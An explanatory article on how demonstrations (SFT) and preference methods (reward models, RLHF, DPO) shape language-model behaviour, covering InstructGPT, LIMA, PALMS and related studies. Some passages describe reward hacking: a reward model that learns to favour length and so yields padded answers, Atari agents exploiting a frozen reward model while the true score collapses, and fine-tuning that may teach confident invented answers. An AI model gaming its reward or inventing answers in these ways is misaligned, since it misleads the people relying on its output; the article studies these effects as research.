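# Human demonstrations and preference optimisation: what each contributes to shaping a language model's behaviour

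## What are demonstrations and preferences, and how does each train a model?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model to predict each next token in an enormous body of text, which is called pretraining. In post-training, they adjust it to behave as people want an assistant to. Post-training uses two main kinds of data about behaviour. A demonstration is a prompt together with one answer that the model learns to reproduce. A preference is a judgement that one of two answers to the same prompt is better.

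A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook still under revision in November 2026, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows similar behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-3. When prompted in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories.

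Both models were doing what they were trained to do, since on the web one writing exercise often follows another. But predicting web text and helping a user are different goals. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the remaining job as selecting which of the model's knowledge and abilities should shape its answers. If half the population believes some falsehood, a model should know about the belief but should not assert it in half of its answers.

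This section uses an invented prompt to explain both kinds of training: "How do I tell my friend that I can't come to her wedding?" A pretrained model might well continue with "She's been planning it for a year and I'm supposed to be a bridesmaid", because on a forum that question is usually the start of a longer post.

### Supervised fine-tuning

An annotator makes a demonstration by writing an answer to a prompt. The answer might begin, "Tell her soon, and phone rather than text." Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the pretrained model to give that answer high probability.

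The training code joins prompt and answer into one string and runs the model over it. At each position in the answer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the code looks up the probability of the token that the annotator actually wrote. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, adds up the negative logarithms of those probabilities. In the notation of Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, with the sum over tokens written out:

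$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big], \qquad \log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_t \log \pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the demonstrated answer, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset $D$. If the model gives "soon" a probability of 5% after "Tell her", that token adds 3.0 to the loss, compared with 0.7 at 50%. The code adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the total loss, then takes the next batch of examples.

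Probabilities at each position sum to one, so raising the probability of "soon" lowers the probability of everything else, including both "gently" and "nothing". The loss does not reflect which alternatives would also have been fine. An annotator who would have been just as happy with "Call her this week" can record that only by writing it as a second demonstration.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

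To collect a preference, developers sample two answers from a model, usually one that has already gone through SFT, and ask an annotator to choose between them rather than write one. For example, answer A might advise phoning soon, giving the reason in a sentence and proposing to celebrate together another day, while answer B advises waiting until the week of the wedding and blaming work. If the annotator picks A, the prompt, the two answers and that choice make up one preference pair. People often find choosing easier than writing an expert answer, and Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may recognise the more helpful answer without being able to write the ideal one.

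A click is not yet a training signal. Most methods get one by assuming that each answer has a hidden score, its reward $r$, and that the chance of an annotator choosing A over B depends only on the gap between their scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When the scores are equal, annotators choose A half the time. They choose A about 73% of the time when its score is higher by 1, and about 95% of the time when it is higher by 3.

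A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), replacing the final layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

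Training on the wedding pair shifts the reward model's scores for A and B further in favour of the preferred response. The shift is large if the model ranked the two in the wrong order and small if it already ranked them correctly.

A reward model's predicted choices depend only on the differences between answers' scores. Zhao gives a short proof that adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves those choices unchanged. The model can therefore rank two answers to the same prompt, but its raw score is no evidence that either is good. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that their annotators' own demonstrations averaged zero.

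### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

The scores then have to change the language model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that answers scoring better than expected become more likely and the others less so. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Its target is

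$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The KL divergence measures how far the new model has moved. It is the average, over answers the new model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for the answer to the reference model's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is.

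The penalty is needed because the reward model has learned from a limited set of answers and can be badly wrong about others. In Zhao's example, annotators often prefer detailed answers because the terse ones leave out something important, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself, and optimisation then produces padding. On the wedding prompt, the result might be four paragraphs of sympathy before any advice. The size of the penalty, set by $\beta$, also needs tuning. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, human ratings were poor with $\beta$ at 0 and at 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02.

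### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF in this form means training a separate reward model and generating fresh answers throughout. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither. They used the fact that the penalised target above has a known best solution, in which an answer's reward fixes how far its probability moves from the reference model's. Read backwards, that relation lets the movement itself stand in for the reward. Substituting it into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

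$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The ratio $\rho(y_w)$ is the chosen answer's probability under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under the reference model. Its logarithm is positive if the answer has become more likely since training began. The ratio $\rho(y_l)$ is the same quantity for the rejected answer. Subtracting the second logarithm from the first gives the margin by which training has shifted the odds towards the annotator's choice, relative to the reference model. The functions $\sigma$ and the negative logarithm then turn a large positive margin into a loss near zero and a large negative margin into a large loss.

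For the wedding pair, both ratios start at 1, so the margin is zero and the loss is 0.69. Each update raises the probability of A and lowers that of B. The update is larger when the model orders the two more wrongly, so a pair it already separates well contributes little. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

The coefficient $\beta$ plays the same role as before, but the penalty is no longer a separate term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the penalty as implicit in the use of the reference model. A small $\beta$ lets the model move far from the reference model before the loss levels off. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the baseline in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, the formula gives A a 90% chance of winning only once the odds of A against B have shifted by a factor of about 3.5 billion. The factor is so large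 because it applies to the probabilities of whole answers. Spread over answers of 100 tokens each, it is a shift of roughly 25% per token.

Because the loss depends only on the margin between the chosen answer A and the rejected answer B, it still falls if A becomes somewhat less likely while B becomes much less likely. In SFT on A, the loss would rise if A became less likely.

### On-policy and off-policy training

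Another difference between the methods lies in whose text the model trains on. Training is on-policy when the answers come from the model as it currently stands, and off-policy when they come from elsewhere, such as a person, another model or an earlier version. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model's way of choosing what to write.)

SFT on human demonstrations is off-policy because the model learns to predict each word of the wedding answer from the annotator's earlier words, not its own. PPO is on-policy because the model writes new answers at every training step. Basic DPO uses a fixed set of answer pairs. If the SFT model wrote them, training starts close to on-policy but becomes less so as the model changes. If the pairs come from a public dataset and the model that wrote them is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the chosen answers,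 so that the reference model is closer to the source of the data.

Suppose the model starts opening every reply about weddings with a joke partway through training. PPO will sample those jokes and the reward model will score them, though the scores may be wrong. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs collected earlier, which contains no such jokes, so it has no direct evidence about them until somebody collects new comparisons.

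### How the two-stage order became standard

In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trace the history of learning from comparisons, starting with simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, followed by text summaries in 2020 and general instruction-following in 2022. The 2022 work, by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, produced the InstructGPT models and popularised the sequence of training on demonstrations, then training a reward model on comparisons, then using reinforcement learning.

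About 40 contractors supplied the human data. The demonstration set had 12,725 training prompts. The contractors wrote 11,295 of them, and OpenAI customers sent the rest. The set contained fewer separate pieces of human work than prompts, because the researchers made several prompts from one instruction by attaching different sets of worked examples to it. The answers were short, averaging 38 tokens on the contractors' prompts and 88 on the customers'.

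For the comparisons, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,207 prompts. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so the reward model had roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs to learn from, minus ties. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,144 prompts without human labels. Contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and the reward model predicted the choices of contractors whose rankings it had not been trained on about 70% of the time.

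Human ratings rose at each stage, from plain GPT-3 to GPT-3 with a few well-chosen examples in its prompt, then to the SFT model, and finally to the model also trained with reinforcement learning. At the largest size, 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to GPT-3 with examples in its prompt 71% of the time. They preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model 73.4% of the time, and even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters.

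The paper also contains an early hint that the choice of demonstrations can matter more than their number. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections of academic language tasks, FLAN and T0. Raters preferred the resulting models to the SFT model only 29.8% and 26.8% of the time, respectively, although the SFT model had trained on only about 13,000 examples. The academic collections leaned towards classification and questions with short, checkable answers, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming. The SFT model's advantage therefore reflects the match between its examples and customers' tasks at least as much as the care taken in writing those examples.

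The two stages differed in data and computing as well as method, so the 73.4% doesn't measure the worth of preferences relative to demonstrations. The second stage used more data, and that data was more relevant to the test, whose prompts came from customers. Customers had written 80% of the prompts in the comparison set but only 11% of those in the demonstration set. The full InstructGPT training also took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, against 4.9 for SFT (pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640). To separate the effect of the method from that of the data, Ouyang and colleagues would have had to train a comparison model on demonstrations for the same 33,207 prompts, which they did not do.

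### Labels without people, and the view to be tested

Either stage can run with less human work than InstructGPT needed. AI feedback means preference labels, scores or critiques from a language model instead of a person. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) lists several such schemes alongside human demonstrations and comparisons. The best known is Constitutional AI, in which people write the principles and a model applies them.

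Self-alignment is training in which a model writes, judges or revises its own training data, with few or no human examples to guide it. The model can draft answers for SFT or rank its own answers for DPO.

The two-stage order has led to a common view that a small set of curated human examples (chosen or edited for quality and coverage) cheaply defines the target behaviour, and preference methods then refine it. In Lambert's moderate version of this view, instruction fine-tuning teaches format and lays the base for following instructions, while preference tuning mostly adjusts style and fits the model to tastes that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability. A third stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, now often follows.

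The view combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false. Demonstrations might set the behaviour but be needed in large numbers, or a few might be enough but still cost more than comparisons that would achieve the same result. The order of the stages is little evidence either way, because it had a practical cause. People rarely sent instructions to plain GPT-3, so OpenAI's contractors had to write the first prompts and answers themselves to produce a model that people would give instructions to. Only then did the company have real requests, and passable answers to them, for the contractors to rank.

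## Why might demonstrations set a behaviour and preferences only refine it?

There are two arguments for thinking that demonstrations set a behaviour and preferences only refine it. First, preference training mostly moves probability between answers the model already gives, so demonstrations have to supply any answer it hardly ever gives. Second, a choice between two answers carries much less information than a written answer does. Each argument holds only under some conditions.

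### Reweighting the answers a model already gives

Under the penalised target of RLHF, with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty, the best possible model gives each answer a probability that Rafailov and colleagues write as

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Each answer's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of those products over all answers, makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

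Suppose, unrealistically, that a model has only three answers to the question about missing a friend's wedding. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the formula gives:

| Answer | Reward | Factor | No demonstrations: before | after | Demonstrations first: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame work | 0 | 1 | 50% | 11.9% | 45% | 4.9% |
| Apologise vaguely | 1 | 7.4 | 49.99% | 88.0% | 45% | 36.0% |
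| Phone soon, give the real reason | 2 | 54.6 | 0.01% | 0.13% | 10% | 59.1% |

Without demonstrations, preference training makes the best answer 13 times as likely, but that answer still appears in only about one in 770 replies. The trained model mostly gives vague apologies. If demonstrations first raise the probability of the best answer to 10%, preference training with the same rewards and penalty raises it to 59%.

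Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, derive the condition for a rare answer to become more likely than a common one. The rare answer's reward advantage, divided by $\beta$, must exceed the logarithm of the common answer's reference probability divided by the rare answer's. The vague apology starts out 4,999 times as likely as the phone call, and the natural logarithm of 4,999 is about 8.5. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the phone call's reward would have to be about 4.3 higher than the apology's, but it is only 1 higher.

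A smaller $\beta$ also closes the gap. At 0.1, the formula raises the phone call from 0.01% to about 82% without any demonstrations. But the same exponential also amplifies errors in the reward. If the reward model overrates an answer by one point, that answer is wrongly boosted by a factor of 7.4 when $\beta$ is 0.5, and of about 22,000 when it is 0.1. Training in rounds, with each round's model serving as the reference for the next, has the same effect more gradually. Five rounds at 0.5 are equivalent to one round at 0.1.

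All this describes where training would end if it worked perfectly. In practice, reinforcement learning can only reinforce a good answer that the model samples. If the phone call has a probability of 0.01%, a batch of 64 samples contains it about 0.6% of the time. At 10%, a batch almost always contains it. Experiments on this "cold start" problem have measured how many demonstrations the model needs before reinforcement learning starts to work. SFT avoids the problem because the annotator's text goes into the training data however low its probability under the model.

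On-policy exploration eases the problem. Each small rise in an answer's probability makes the next batch more likely to include it, so a rare answer can become more likely once the model has sampled it. Some online methods also add a bonus to the training target to encourage more varied answers, as *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), online DPO, which collects new pairs from the model as it trains, beat ordinary DPO on a fixed set by 56.6% on AlpacaEval and 45.6% on ArenaHard, two benchmarks on which a language model judges the answers. This advantage may shrink as models grow. When *Aletheia* (2026) compared offline DPO with an online method for training models that check code, the online method's lead fell from 23 points at 1.5 billion parameters to under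 7 at 14 billion.

Some measurements closely fit the reweighting picture. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve but lost a few rare successes. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) found that, for models with 3 billion parameters, just sampling in a way that favours the base model's most likely answers could compete with reinforcement learning on task rewards. Both results come from task rewards rather than human preferences, though the formula is the same.

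Li and Liu nevertheless object to drawing the line between SFT and reinforcement learning, because both can be written as a reweighting of the pretrained model. They think the important questions are whether the model could practically have produced the behaviour before training, and where the candidate answers come from. Suppose a person writes the phone-call answer and a developer adds it to a DPO dataset as the chosen answer in a pair. DPO can then raise its probability even though the model would have written it only once in 10,000 replies. A preference dataset that includes outside answers introduces new behaviour much as demonstrations do.

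They also place much instruction following, formatting and style among the behaviours that a pretrained model already produces reliably. Demonstrations and preferences push these behaviours in the same direction, and neither has to come first to make them reachable. The argument is strongest for behaviour that is rare in the starting model and absent from the preference data.

### Bits in a label, bits in an answer

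A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, and noise reduces that. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. At that rate, if either answer is equally likely to win, one contractor's label carries only about 0.16 bits about what another would have chosen. Ranking more answers adds information more slowly than it adds pairs. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, but together they carry at most 18.5 bits.

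A written answer carries far more information than a single preference. The amount, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave the answer. If a model gives the tokens of an 88-token answer an average probability of 25% (using the geometric mean), the answer carries 176 bits. The phone call in the table, with a probability of one in 10,000, carries about 13 bits. Identifying it through yes-or-no questions would take about 13 questions, each perfectly chosen and correctly answered, whereas an annotator can identify it immediately by writing it down.

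Most of the 176 bits, however, concern incidental wording, such as "phone rather than text" instead of "call, don't message". Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that SFT has to learn this detail too, because nothing in a demonstration separates it from the useful part. A reward carries less information, but more of it is relevant. Over many samples, the features that earn reward stay correlated with it, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out.

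They tested this by restricting how much of the model could change. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model that solved 76% of a set of school-level maths problems, and trained only 13 adjustable numbers. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 91%, and SFT raised it to 83%. With 120 numbers, the scores were 95% and 84%, and SFT worked best when at least a million numbers could change. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports a similar result. In one of its runs, the rewards from 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each supplied at most 320,000 bits of information, and training a very small add-on to the network worked as well as training the whole network.

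These rewards came from checking answers to maths problems, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Human preferences are a noisier signal, since an annotator's choice may reflect an answer's length as much as its honesty. The experiments show that a few bits of information can be enough when they are relevant to the behaviour being trained, but they don't show how often annotators' choices provide such information.

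They also started from a model that already succeeded most of the time. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, suggests why this matters. It argues that reinforcement learning supplies few bits of information, but that these bear directly on the goal, so they can make small, very precise changes to a model but not large ones. Developers therefore first use "mid-training", further next-token training on text resembling the target behaviour, until some of the model's attempts succeed. If the essay is right, reward or preference training must follow a stage that supplies a lot of information. That stage need not use a small curated set of human answers, since mid-training relies on quantity.

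### The precedent in games and robots

Researchers developed the practice of training on demonstrations first and comparisons second in games and robotics, before it became routine for chatbots. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine Atari games without access to the score. An agent first imitated an expert's recorded games. Annotators then compared clips of its play, each about 1.7 seconds long. The agent learned by reinforcement from a reward model fitted to those comparisons, while the labelling continued. In most runs, a script with access to the true score replaced the annotators.

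Combining demonstrations with about 1,000 comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. How much the demonstrations added depended on the game. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone produced no progress, because an agent exploring at random rarely does anything that an annotator could usefully prefer. Demonstrations also helped greatly in Hero and Q\*bert, and even a fifth of them, typically one recorded game, made a clear difference. In most of the remaining games they added nothing significant, and in Enduro they did harm because the expert played it poorly. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

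Comparisons did not always refine what the agent had learned by imitation. In Private Eye they badly damaged it, unless the researchers also used the demonstrations to generate labels. When the researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent on it, the agent in some games found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the real score collapsed. Such loopholes didn't last when people or the script kept labelling.

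In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) explicitly gave demonstrations and preferences different roles in teaching robots. They describe preference queries as "comparatively more accurate but less informative than demonstrations". They assume that what a person wants is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance from an obstacle. Their method, DemPref, uses demonstrations to narrow down the plausible weights, and the robot then asks for comparisons chosen to rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible. In a study with 15 people and a real robot arm, users rated DemPref above a method that inferred the reward from demonstrations alone.

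*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) presents a theorem that collecting demonstrations before comparisons is the most efficient way to gather the data. The robot in this setting actively chooses which comparisons to ask for, using what it learned from the demonstrations. Annotators for language models more often rank whatever answers the model happened to sample, which weakens the analogy. Pretraining also weakens it, because a language model has already read many examples of tasks like replying to a wedding invitation, while the Atari agents knew nothing before their demonstrations.

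### What a demonstration leaves out

Demonstrations also have weaknesses that better writing would not fix. Because judging an answer takes less skill than writing one, comparisons can train a model to give better answers than any annotator could write. Ibarz and colleagues point out that imitation cannot significantly outperform the demonstrator, whereas their agents, trained with comparisons, outplayed people at Pong and Enduro. People may also prefer behaviour that differs from their own. Palan and colleagues cite research in which people wanted a self-driving car to drive less aggressively than they did. Similarly, an annotator who would in real life text the bride a weak excuse may still recognise that the phone call is better advice.

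This cap comes from the data, and developers can raise it. Li and Liu note that the answers used for SFT may come from a search, from a stronger model, or from samples that a checker has filtered. An editor who keeps the best of five human answers is also using judgement, so a curated set of demonstrations already contains some preference information. Human judgement is not always reliable, either. In Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, real annotators' labels worked clearly worse than the script's. Some annotators had tried to encourage moves that looked promising, and the resulting reward left the agent stuck in repetitive play.

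Demonstrations also provide no negative evidence. The wedding demonstration fits "be honest", "be brief" and "always recommend a phone call" equally well, and SFT on that one answer does not distinguish between them. Whether models pick up the intended rule from many such examples is an experimental question. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argues from learning theory that a careless teacher who only gives examples can leave out the crucial ones, so the learner settles on the wrong rule. A learner who can test a guess and be told "no" is much harder to mislead, as long as the teacher answers truthfully.

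Preference pairs only partly supply that "no". If the rejected answer is dishonest and long and doesn't mention phoning, the label doesn't show which fault mattered. The learner in Goldberg's argument also chooses its own guesses, which is possible in on-policy training but not with a fixed set of pairs.

### Copying facts the model does not know

Goldberg considers another argument stronger, and credits it to a talk by John Schulman, then at OpenAI. It concerns questions that a model has to answer from its own stored knowledge. Suppose an annotator writes a correct answer to a question about an obscure author. If the model already has the fact, SFT strengthens the link between such questions and what it knows. If it lacks the fact, SFT still pushes it to produce the answer. The model may just memorise the fact or, worse, learn more generally to give confident, specific answers whether or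 not it has any basis for them. The annotator can't avoid this, because nobody knows exactly which facts the model has.

Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts. Invented answers will usually be wrong and score badly, so over time the model should do better by relying on what it knows or admitting ignorance. Goldberg suggests a high reward for a correct answer, a fairly low one for "I don't know" and a strongly negative one for an error. But if the model never says "I don't know", the algorithm can't reward that answer, so even in arguing for reinforcement learning he recommends the usual order, demonstrating some such answers first.

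The argument also applies to demonstrations written by an AI. A model trained to copy another model's answers will copy facts that only the other model has learned, and may start declining questions it could have answered.

One of Goldberg's readers pointed out in reply that in Ouyang and colleagues' own results, the SFT models made things up less often than the models trained further with reinforcement learning. Another answered that this held only at the largest size and that the difference was small. Either way, the result does not fit the simple claim that SFT causes invention and RLHF fixes it. One reason may be that Schulman's argument depends on a scorer who catches false statements, and an annotator who doesn't check the obscure author's dates may well prefer the confident wrong answer.

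Fine-tuning a model on unknown facts does not always lead it to make things up. *The Future of Facts* (2026) fine-tuned models on fictional facts, and the models learned them. They could recognise a correct statement of a fact before they could produce it. With too few exposures, recognition could be well above chance while production was still near zero.

### When judging is simpler than writing

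*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference between producing and checking, the generation-verification gap, to explain why reinforcement learning helps. The benefit is puzzling because a reward model can lose information from its preference pairs but cannot add any, and the language model's own samples contain no new human judgements. The paper proves that training through a reward model gives the same result as training on the pairs directly if optimisation is perfect and the reward model and language model can represent the same set of reward functions. In practice, training through a reward model usually works better.

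One experiment compared offline and online DPO for training models to summarise Reddit posts, keeping as much else as possible the same. Both methods used the same starting model and the same human preferences. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new preference pair. Judged by GPT-4o, online training produced clearly better summaries. It even improved a model that had already been through offline DPO on the same human data.

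The researchers then tested rival explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples simply make the search easier. Online training still improved results when all the preference data came from one narrow source, so the reward model's advantage did not depend on varied data. The remaining explanation was that a good judge of summaries is simpler to learn than a good writer of them. In their illustration, a model can learn to judge routes through a maze from a few that reach the exit without crossing a wall, but to walk the maze it needs the right direction at every junction. Learning the judge first narrows the search to writers that would satisfy some simple judge. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the summariser picked out good summaries about as well as one of equal size.

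The hypothesis predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. To test this, the researchers first cut the summaries to two words, which left hardly anything to plan, and online training gained about 1% at most. They also replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which scores overlap with a particular human-written summary. To judge by that standard, a model would in effect need the reference summary, which it could then simply write out. With this judge, online training gained nothing. A task with no room for improvement would give the same result, but another pass of ordinary DPO raised the ROUGE-L score slightly, so there was some room left.

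Strictly, this compares two ways of using preferences. A theorem by Setlur and colleagues, which *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) applies to robots, is more directly about demonstrations. When experts solve the same task in different ways, a model that imitates them falls short of the best reward by an amount that shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. If the model uses a learned verifier instead, the shortfall can shrink as $1/n$. With 100 times as much data, the imitator's shortfall falls to a tenth at best, while the other model's can fall to a hundredth. Human writers would certainly answer the wedding question in different ways, but the theorem only gives rates of improvement, so it can't show which method is ahead at 1,000 examples.

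Swamy and colleagues expect online training to help most where good behaviour takes long planning, as in extended conversations or multi-step tasks, and to lose its advantage once there are enough preferences to determine the right action in every situation. Their summarisation experiments were far from that point, since the advantage stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points of win rate as they varied the amount of preference data. On tasks like these, preferences could do much more than refine behaviour, provided the model sometimes produces a good answer for the judge to pick out.

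## How few curated examples are enough?

If a pretrained model can already write good answers, very few demonstrations may be enough to make those answers common. Three experiments between 2021 and 2023 made this idea popular. The first used 80 examples, the second used 1,000, and the third used three examples in a prompt with no training. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the idea "a dominant perspective", and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) compares a small curated set to simple advice from a teacher in office hours, after which everything makes sense.

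### Eighty answers on sensitive subjects

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) of OpenAI tried to change GPT-3's stance on sensitive subjects. They chose eight categories, including relationships, terrorism and human characteristics such as beauty, and wrote down the position the model should take on each. On beauty, for example, it should oppose unhealthy standards and treat attractiveness as subjective. They hired a professional writer to answer 80 questions in 40 to 340 words each. Only ten of the questions targeted categories where GPT-3 had done badly, while the other 70 covered broad topics, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. In an earlier attempt, one of the researchers had written the answers herself, and the model trained on them produced substandard output.

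They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes and compared each with the original model and with a control model trained on 100 snippets from books and Wikipedia. The test had 40 questions, 34 of them unlike anything in the training set. Three raters scored how well each answer matched the intended position, without knowing which model had produced it, and an automatic classifier scored toxicity. The models trained on the 80 answers did better on both measures, and the largest models improved most. On most standard capability tests, the largest model stayed within 1% of its original accuracy.

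The control snippets were prose extracts, not answers to questions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the chosen positions from the effect of seeing questions answered well. Training on the 70 broad answers alone would have shown how much the ten sensitive ones contributed, but the paper reports no such run. The researchers chose the size of the set for reasons that had little to do with values. In trial runs, punctuation, answer length and success in answering the question had mostly levelled off at around 60 examples, so they planned for slightly more. The raters scored agreement with a position rather than factual accuracy, and the test contained no conversations.

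### A thousand examples for a general assistant

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples and used no preference training. People had written most of the answers for other purposes. The researchers took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an academic collection of language tasks. They wrote the remaining 200 themselves, in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant.

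The set contained few examples but a lot of text. Based on the average lengths in the paper, the answers total nearly 700,000 tokens, about half of them from wikiHow articles. The same calculation gives roughly 550,000 tokens for InstructGPT's demonstrations, which were far more numerous but much shorter.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of five other models on 300 prompts, most of which the researchers had written. They rated LIMA's answer as equal to or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. Results were similar when GPT-4 judged the answers using the same instructions as the crowd workers.

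These percentages include ties, and DaVinci003 was built on a different pretrained model, so they don't show that 1,000 demonstrations beat RLHF. In the fairest comparison, raters preferred LIMA to a copy of the same LLaMA model trained on the Alpaca dataset's 52,000 examples, most of which had AI-written answers.

To find out why, Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model on different sets of examples and had ChatGPT grade its helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the grade by half a point. Using up to 16 times as many filtered answers didn't raise it. However, all the extra answers came from the same site, and ChatGPT's helpfulness grade was the only measure.

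LIMA's original training data contained only single exchanges, and in six of ten test conversations the model failed to follow the prompt within three turns. The researchers then added 30 dialogues to the training data, ten they wrote themselves and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comment threads. The share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to one in 46. This is a large effect for 30 examples, but it rests on only ten conversations per model, which the researchers conducted and graded themselves.

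### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues presented these results as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". For the wedding question, fine-tuning would teach the model to write like the person giving advice instead of the person asking for it.

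On this view, a pretrained model might not need further training at all. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first measured how much that training changes. They had a chat model answer a question, then gave the pretrained version the same question and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. With Llama-2 7B, the chat model's token was the pretrained model's first choice at 78% of positions and among its top three at 92%. Many of the exceptions were words like "However", "Thank" and "cannot", and the two models differed most near the start of an answer.

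This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the pretrained model was always continuing an answer that the chat model had begun. In a 200-token answer, the remaining 8% is 16 tokens where the pretrained model would probably have written something else, and an early "cannot" can determine whether the user gets any help. The measurement does show that a pretrained model can continue an answer competently once the opening words are in place.

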